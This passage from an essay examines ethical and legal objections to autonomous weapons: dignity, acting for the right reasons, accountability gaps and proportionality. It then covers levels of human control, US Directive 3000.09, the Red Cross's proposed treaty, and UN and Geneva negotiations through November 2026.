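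The rules are hard to put into code. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain that a weapon must recognise when an enemy is surrendering, is pretending to, or is too badly hurt to fight. It must also recognise when a civilian has lost protection by taking a direct part in the fighting, which is especially difficult in a confused city battle. Software that learns to recognise objects can also make mistakes that no person would. In tests that Amoroso and Tamburrini describe, changing a few pixels made a program label a school bus as an ostrich, and small alterations to a model turtle made another program label it as a rifle. An enemy could exploit such weaknesses.

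Arkin accepts that these problems are daunting, and his claim is about what machines could achieve. Amoroso and Tamburrini disagree with him partly because they compare robots with a competent and conscientious soldier, while he compares them with soldiers as they are, including the frightened and the vengeful. Arkin's comparison is the right one for predicting civilian deaths, provided it includes what armies could achieve with better training and supervision. His survey shows a problem with soldiers' conduct, but it can't show that replacing soldiers is the best remedy. Arkin himself suggests that robots could also watch the soldiers beside them and report crimes.

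### Suppose the weapon never made a mistake

Many objections to autonomous weapons are about errors, such as the shooting down of the Tornado, so it helps to imagine a weapon that makes none. It always correctly identifies who is a soldier, who has surrendered and who is in the next room, and it hits only what it aims at.

Even a weapon with perfect sensors couldn't settle every legal question. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose the weapon predicts with certainty that destroying an ammunition truck will kill two passers-by. Someone still has to decide whether those deaths would be excessive. A commander could set a limit in advance, but it may be too high a few hours later if the enemy has begun to retreat and the truck hardly matters anymore.

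### Dignity

Opponents of autonomous weapons who rely on dignity think a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if the decision is lawful and correct, because it doesn't know what a life is or what it is like to lose one. Amoroso and Tamburrini focus on the victim, who has no chance to appeal to the humanity he shares with the people on the other side. Governments make a similar argument. After a vote in 2023, Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

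George Orwell wrote in an essay about the Spanish Civil War that he once saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot at fascists and was entitled to shoot this one, but he didn't, because the man was so visibly a fellow creature. A perfectly accurate autonomous weapon would have identified the man as a lawful target and killed him. Dignity therefore gives a reason against the weapon that better accuracy can't remove.

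Critics reply that most people who die in modern war have no chance to move their killer to mercy. A gunner 20 kilometres away, for example, can't see the people he kills. If dignity requires that chance, then artillery and guided missiles violate it too, and few opponents of autonomous weapons want to ban them.

Opponents can respond by requiring only that a person decide to attack this target now, and be able to take into account that it is a human being. Someone who fires a guided missile at a chosen building can meet that requirement, but someone who lays an anti-personnel mine can't, because the mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years later. This weaker requirement therefore rules out mines and permits most guided missiles. Opponents can accept that result, since most states have banned anti-personnel mines, although mainly because mines kill soldiers and children indiscriminately.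 But if mines already fail the requirement, opponents can't present autonomous weapons as a wholly new kind of wrong.

The argument doesn't extend to surgery on a patient who has agreed to it. A robot that clips his artery is serving a purpose of his own, and nobody is treating him as an object to remove. Physical restraint is closer to the use of a weapon. If a robot in a psychiatric ward pins a man to his bed, he may need to plead that he can't breathe or that he has calmed down, and someone who can understand him should be there. The restraint can end and he can complain afterwards, so the objection is weaker than it is against killing, but it still applies. Amoroso and Tamburrini's statement of the argument also covers decisions about property, which seems too broad unless it is limited to serious losses such as a home. A machine that wrongly keeps someone's parking deposit hardly offends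 against his dignity.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make two objections to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules can't exercise it. The ammunition truck gives some support to this. The second is that even if the first objection fails, and a machine's choices match those of a good person in every case, the machine would not make them for the right reasons, because it doesn't act for reasons at all.

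One argument for the importance of reasons starts with human soldiers. A soldier might feel nothing about the people he kills, yet obey every order and every law of war, and kill exactly the people a decent soldier would have killed. Many of us would still rather not send him, even if we could be sure that he would never misbehave. If his indifference is a moral defect in his killing, then killing by a machine has the same defect, however accurate the machine is.

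Michael Robillard replies in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that the weapon only carries out decisions its designers and commanders have already made, and they can have good reasons for them. A bullet doesn't act for the right reasons either, and nobody objects to bullets on that ground. The objection therefore depends on treating the weapon as an agent whose motives can be judged while denying that it can have good ones.

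Robillard's reply works for a weapon with a narrow task. A commander who sends one to destroy the tanks in an otherwise empty valley has chosen to attack those tanks, and her reasons cover everything the weapon does. The reply works less well if she orders a weapon to find and kill enemy fighters in a city for a week. She has a reason for the general policy, but when the weapon kills a particular man on the fourth day, no one has a reason for killing him in particular. Mines have the same problem, but a missile aimed at a chosen target does not. This suggests the problem is that no person considers the particular attack, which is already the objection in the dignity argument.

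The objection is weaker outside war. A patient who learns that his surgeon cares only about money has little to complain about if the operation goes perfectly, and he would have no complaint about a robot's motives. Restraint is again an intermediate case. A nurse who holds a patient down out of spite wrongs him even if the restraint was necessary, but a machine can't be spiteful. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim only that a machine's decision would be morally deficient in one respect, so they don't rule out using such weapons where the benefits are large enough.

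### Somebody to answer for a death

The remaining objection is Sparrow's argument that nobody would be responsible for what the weapon does. This is more pressing in criminal law because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, a war crime requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Perhaps nobody who built, reviewed or used the weapon met that requirement, in which case a court could find that a massacre had taken place but be unable to convict anyone.

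Better accuracy weakens this objection. If a weapon never struck unlawfully by mistake, the only crimes left would be those people used it to commit, and a commander who orders it to kill prisoners is plainly guilty. Even with today's weapons, the responsibility gap is smaller than it looks, because a commander who knows that a weapon often mistakes civilians for soldiers is reckless to release it in a crowded street.

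Mines also do badly on this test, because investigators may never learn who laid a mine that kills a child 20 years after a war. The person who chose a guided missile's target can usually be identified. The objection also applies to surgery and restraint, but an insurer can pay for an injured patient's care whoever was at fault, while money is a much less adequate response to a massacre.

### Which objections depend on performance

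Amoroso and Tamburrini add an objection about consequences beyond the battlefield. Arkin's case depends on everything else staying the same, but autonomous weapons could spread to terrorists and repressive governments, start an arms race, or interact so fast that fighting escalates before anyone can stop it. Leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may also start more wars.

| Objection | Would perfect accuracy answer it? | Does it also condemn mines or guided missiles? | Does it extend to surgery or restraint? |
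|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon would break the laws of war | Mostly, though not the weighing of civilian deaths | Mines that can't tell soldiers from civilians | Only as a general demand for competence |
| Dignity | No | Mines, but not missiles aimed at a chosen target | To restraint, but not to surgery with consent |
| Right reasons | No | Mines, but not missiles aimed at a chosen target | Weakly |
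| Nobody is answerable | Mostly | Mines, and missiles only when they malfunction | Yes, but compensation does more to help |
| Danger to peace | No, and it could make wars more tempting | Any weapon that is cheap and easy to spread | No |

Supporters of the two objections that hold in principle, dignity and right reasons, should admit that acting on them could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians by mistake in a campaign and the perfect weapon would kill none. Refusing to use the weapon would protect enemy soldiers from being killed by a machine, but ten civilians would die. Their claim not to be killed by mistake seems at least as strong as a soldier's claim that a person should consider his case. Dignity is a good reason to keep the decision with a person when the results are about equal, but not when many more people would die.

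Armies can avoid much of this conflict by reversing the Patriot's arrangement. A person would select each target, and the machine could block the shot, as Arkin's governor does. The machine would stop many shots that a frightened soldier should not take, and the soldier could still spare the man with the trousers. This is too slow for intercepting missiles, but the concern about dignity does not apply there because the target is not a person.

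No weapon comes close to perfect accuracy, so objections based on performance are enough for now to justify strict limits. Objections in principle will matter more if performance improves, because people who objected only to the errors will then have no reason left to object.

### Three jobs for the person

When governments began formal talks on autonomous weapons in 2017, many were already asking what meaningful human control would require. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the objections to these weapons to define three jobs for the person in control. These jobs overlap with the tracking and tracing conditions for surgical robots, but add a requirement about who makes the decision.

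The person should be a fail-safe who prevents the weapon's errors from becoming unlawful attacks. The person should also secure accountability, so that somebody meets the conditions for responsibility if the attack is a crime. Finally, the person should exercise moral agency, so that a human being rather than a machine makes the decision that affects other people's rights.

The crew that shot down the Tornado could do none of these properly. They had no independent information that would have let them catch the error. An investigator could name them because they approved the launch, but blaming them for a decision largely determined by their equipment and training would have made them a moral crumple zone. They thought they were destroying a missile, so they never decided to kill two men, and a person can exercise moral agency over a killing only if she knows she is killing someone.

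### Varying control with the weapon and its use

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey to describe who controls the critical functions.

| Level | Who selects and attacks the target |
|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve the attack |
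| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can abort |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks, following goals that people set when planning or activating it |

They propose L1 and L2 as the default for all weapons. States could agree internationally on exceptions at lower levels of human control, but only where the person can still do all three jobs. They would judge this by what the weapon attacks, where and for how long it operates, and how its perception and decision-making work. A weapon that searches for and attacks people in a town all day would not qualify. Their examples of acceptable exceptions include a defensive system that targets incoming missiles and projectiles.

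The Patriot is such a system, and it killed three airmen. Their deaths show that the exception can't depend only on what the weapon is for, though they don't refute the proposal. States could reasonably allow L4 on a warship alone at sea, where almost anything approaching at three times the speed of sound is a missile. Over Kuwait in 2003, friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles, so the same level of control was much more dangerous. Amoroso and Tamburrini's question about where the weapon operates can account for this difference if states ask it again whenever an army moves the weapon.

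Control that is high on paper may also be low in practice. Suppose the program suggests 200 targets a day to an officer who has eight hours to examine them, or 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. If checking a target properly takes 20 minutes, she can check 24 and has to take the other 176 on trust. Her army would report that it works at L2, although for most targets she does no more than the people who shot down the Tornado did at L3. Like other supervisors, she needs training and clear information, but a limit on the number of targets per officer would probably be just as useful.

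### What the United States and the Red Cross want

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the existing laws of war apply to them. The best-known national policy is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

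The directive doesn't ban any level of autonomy, and "judgment" requires less than "control". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding carefully to launch a weapon that she can't recall. The review process helps with two of the three jobs, errors and accountability, but the directive doesn't guarantee that a person will consider each killing. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if the military need is urgent, which is when a hurried decision is most likely.

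The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, as well as those that target people. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting them to military objects, to places without civilians, and to short periods in which a person can supervise them and switch them off. Better technology could make the ban on unpredictable weapons unnecessary, but the ban on targeting people would apply even to perfect weapons, so it needs support from an argument such as one based on dignity.

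### Votes in New York and talks in Geneva

The United Nations General Assembly can't impose a treaty, but its votes show how much support one has. Its disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* records that Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. The full Assembly adopted a further resolution by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024, at the session described in the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. It adopted another by 164 to 6 a year later, according to its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

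In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The number in favour has hardly changed since the first resolution in 2023, which the United States neither opposed nor abstained on. The change in the US position matters more than a single vote usually would, because a treaty can do little about weapons whose main developers stay outside it.

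States were more sharply divided over nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the Assembly demanded human control over the systems that command them, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine. The American, British and French governments had already said in 2022 that they would keep people in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, so they may object to the Assembly demanding this limit rather than to the limit itself.

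The talks that could produce a treaty take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the convention's review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked the conference to turn these elements into a treaty within a year. Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

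About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended early on Saturday 21 November. Delegates gave the experts two more years to draw up an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the text refers to developing an instrument instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

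Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not given a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both reactions are fair, because the experts now have a task and a deadline, but the states that object to binding rules can still block them in 2028.

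Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to leave this framework and write a treaty elsewhere. Governments did that for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, both times without the United States or Russia. Such a treaty could ban weapons that target people even if some military powers didn't agree. It wouldn't bind countries that stayed out, but they could have more trouble finding allies to host or buy these weapons.
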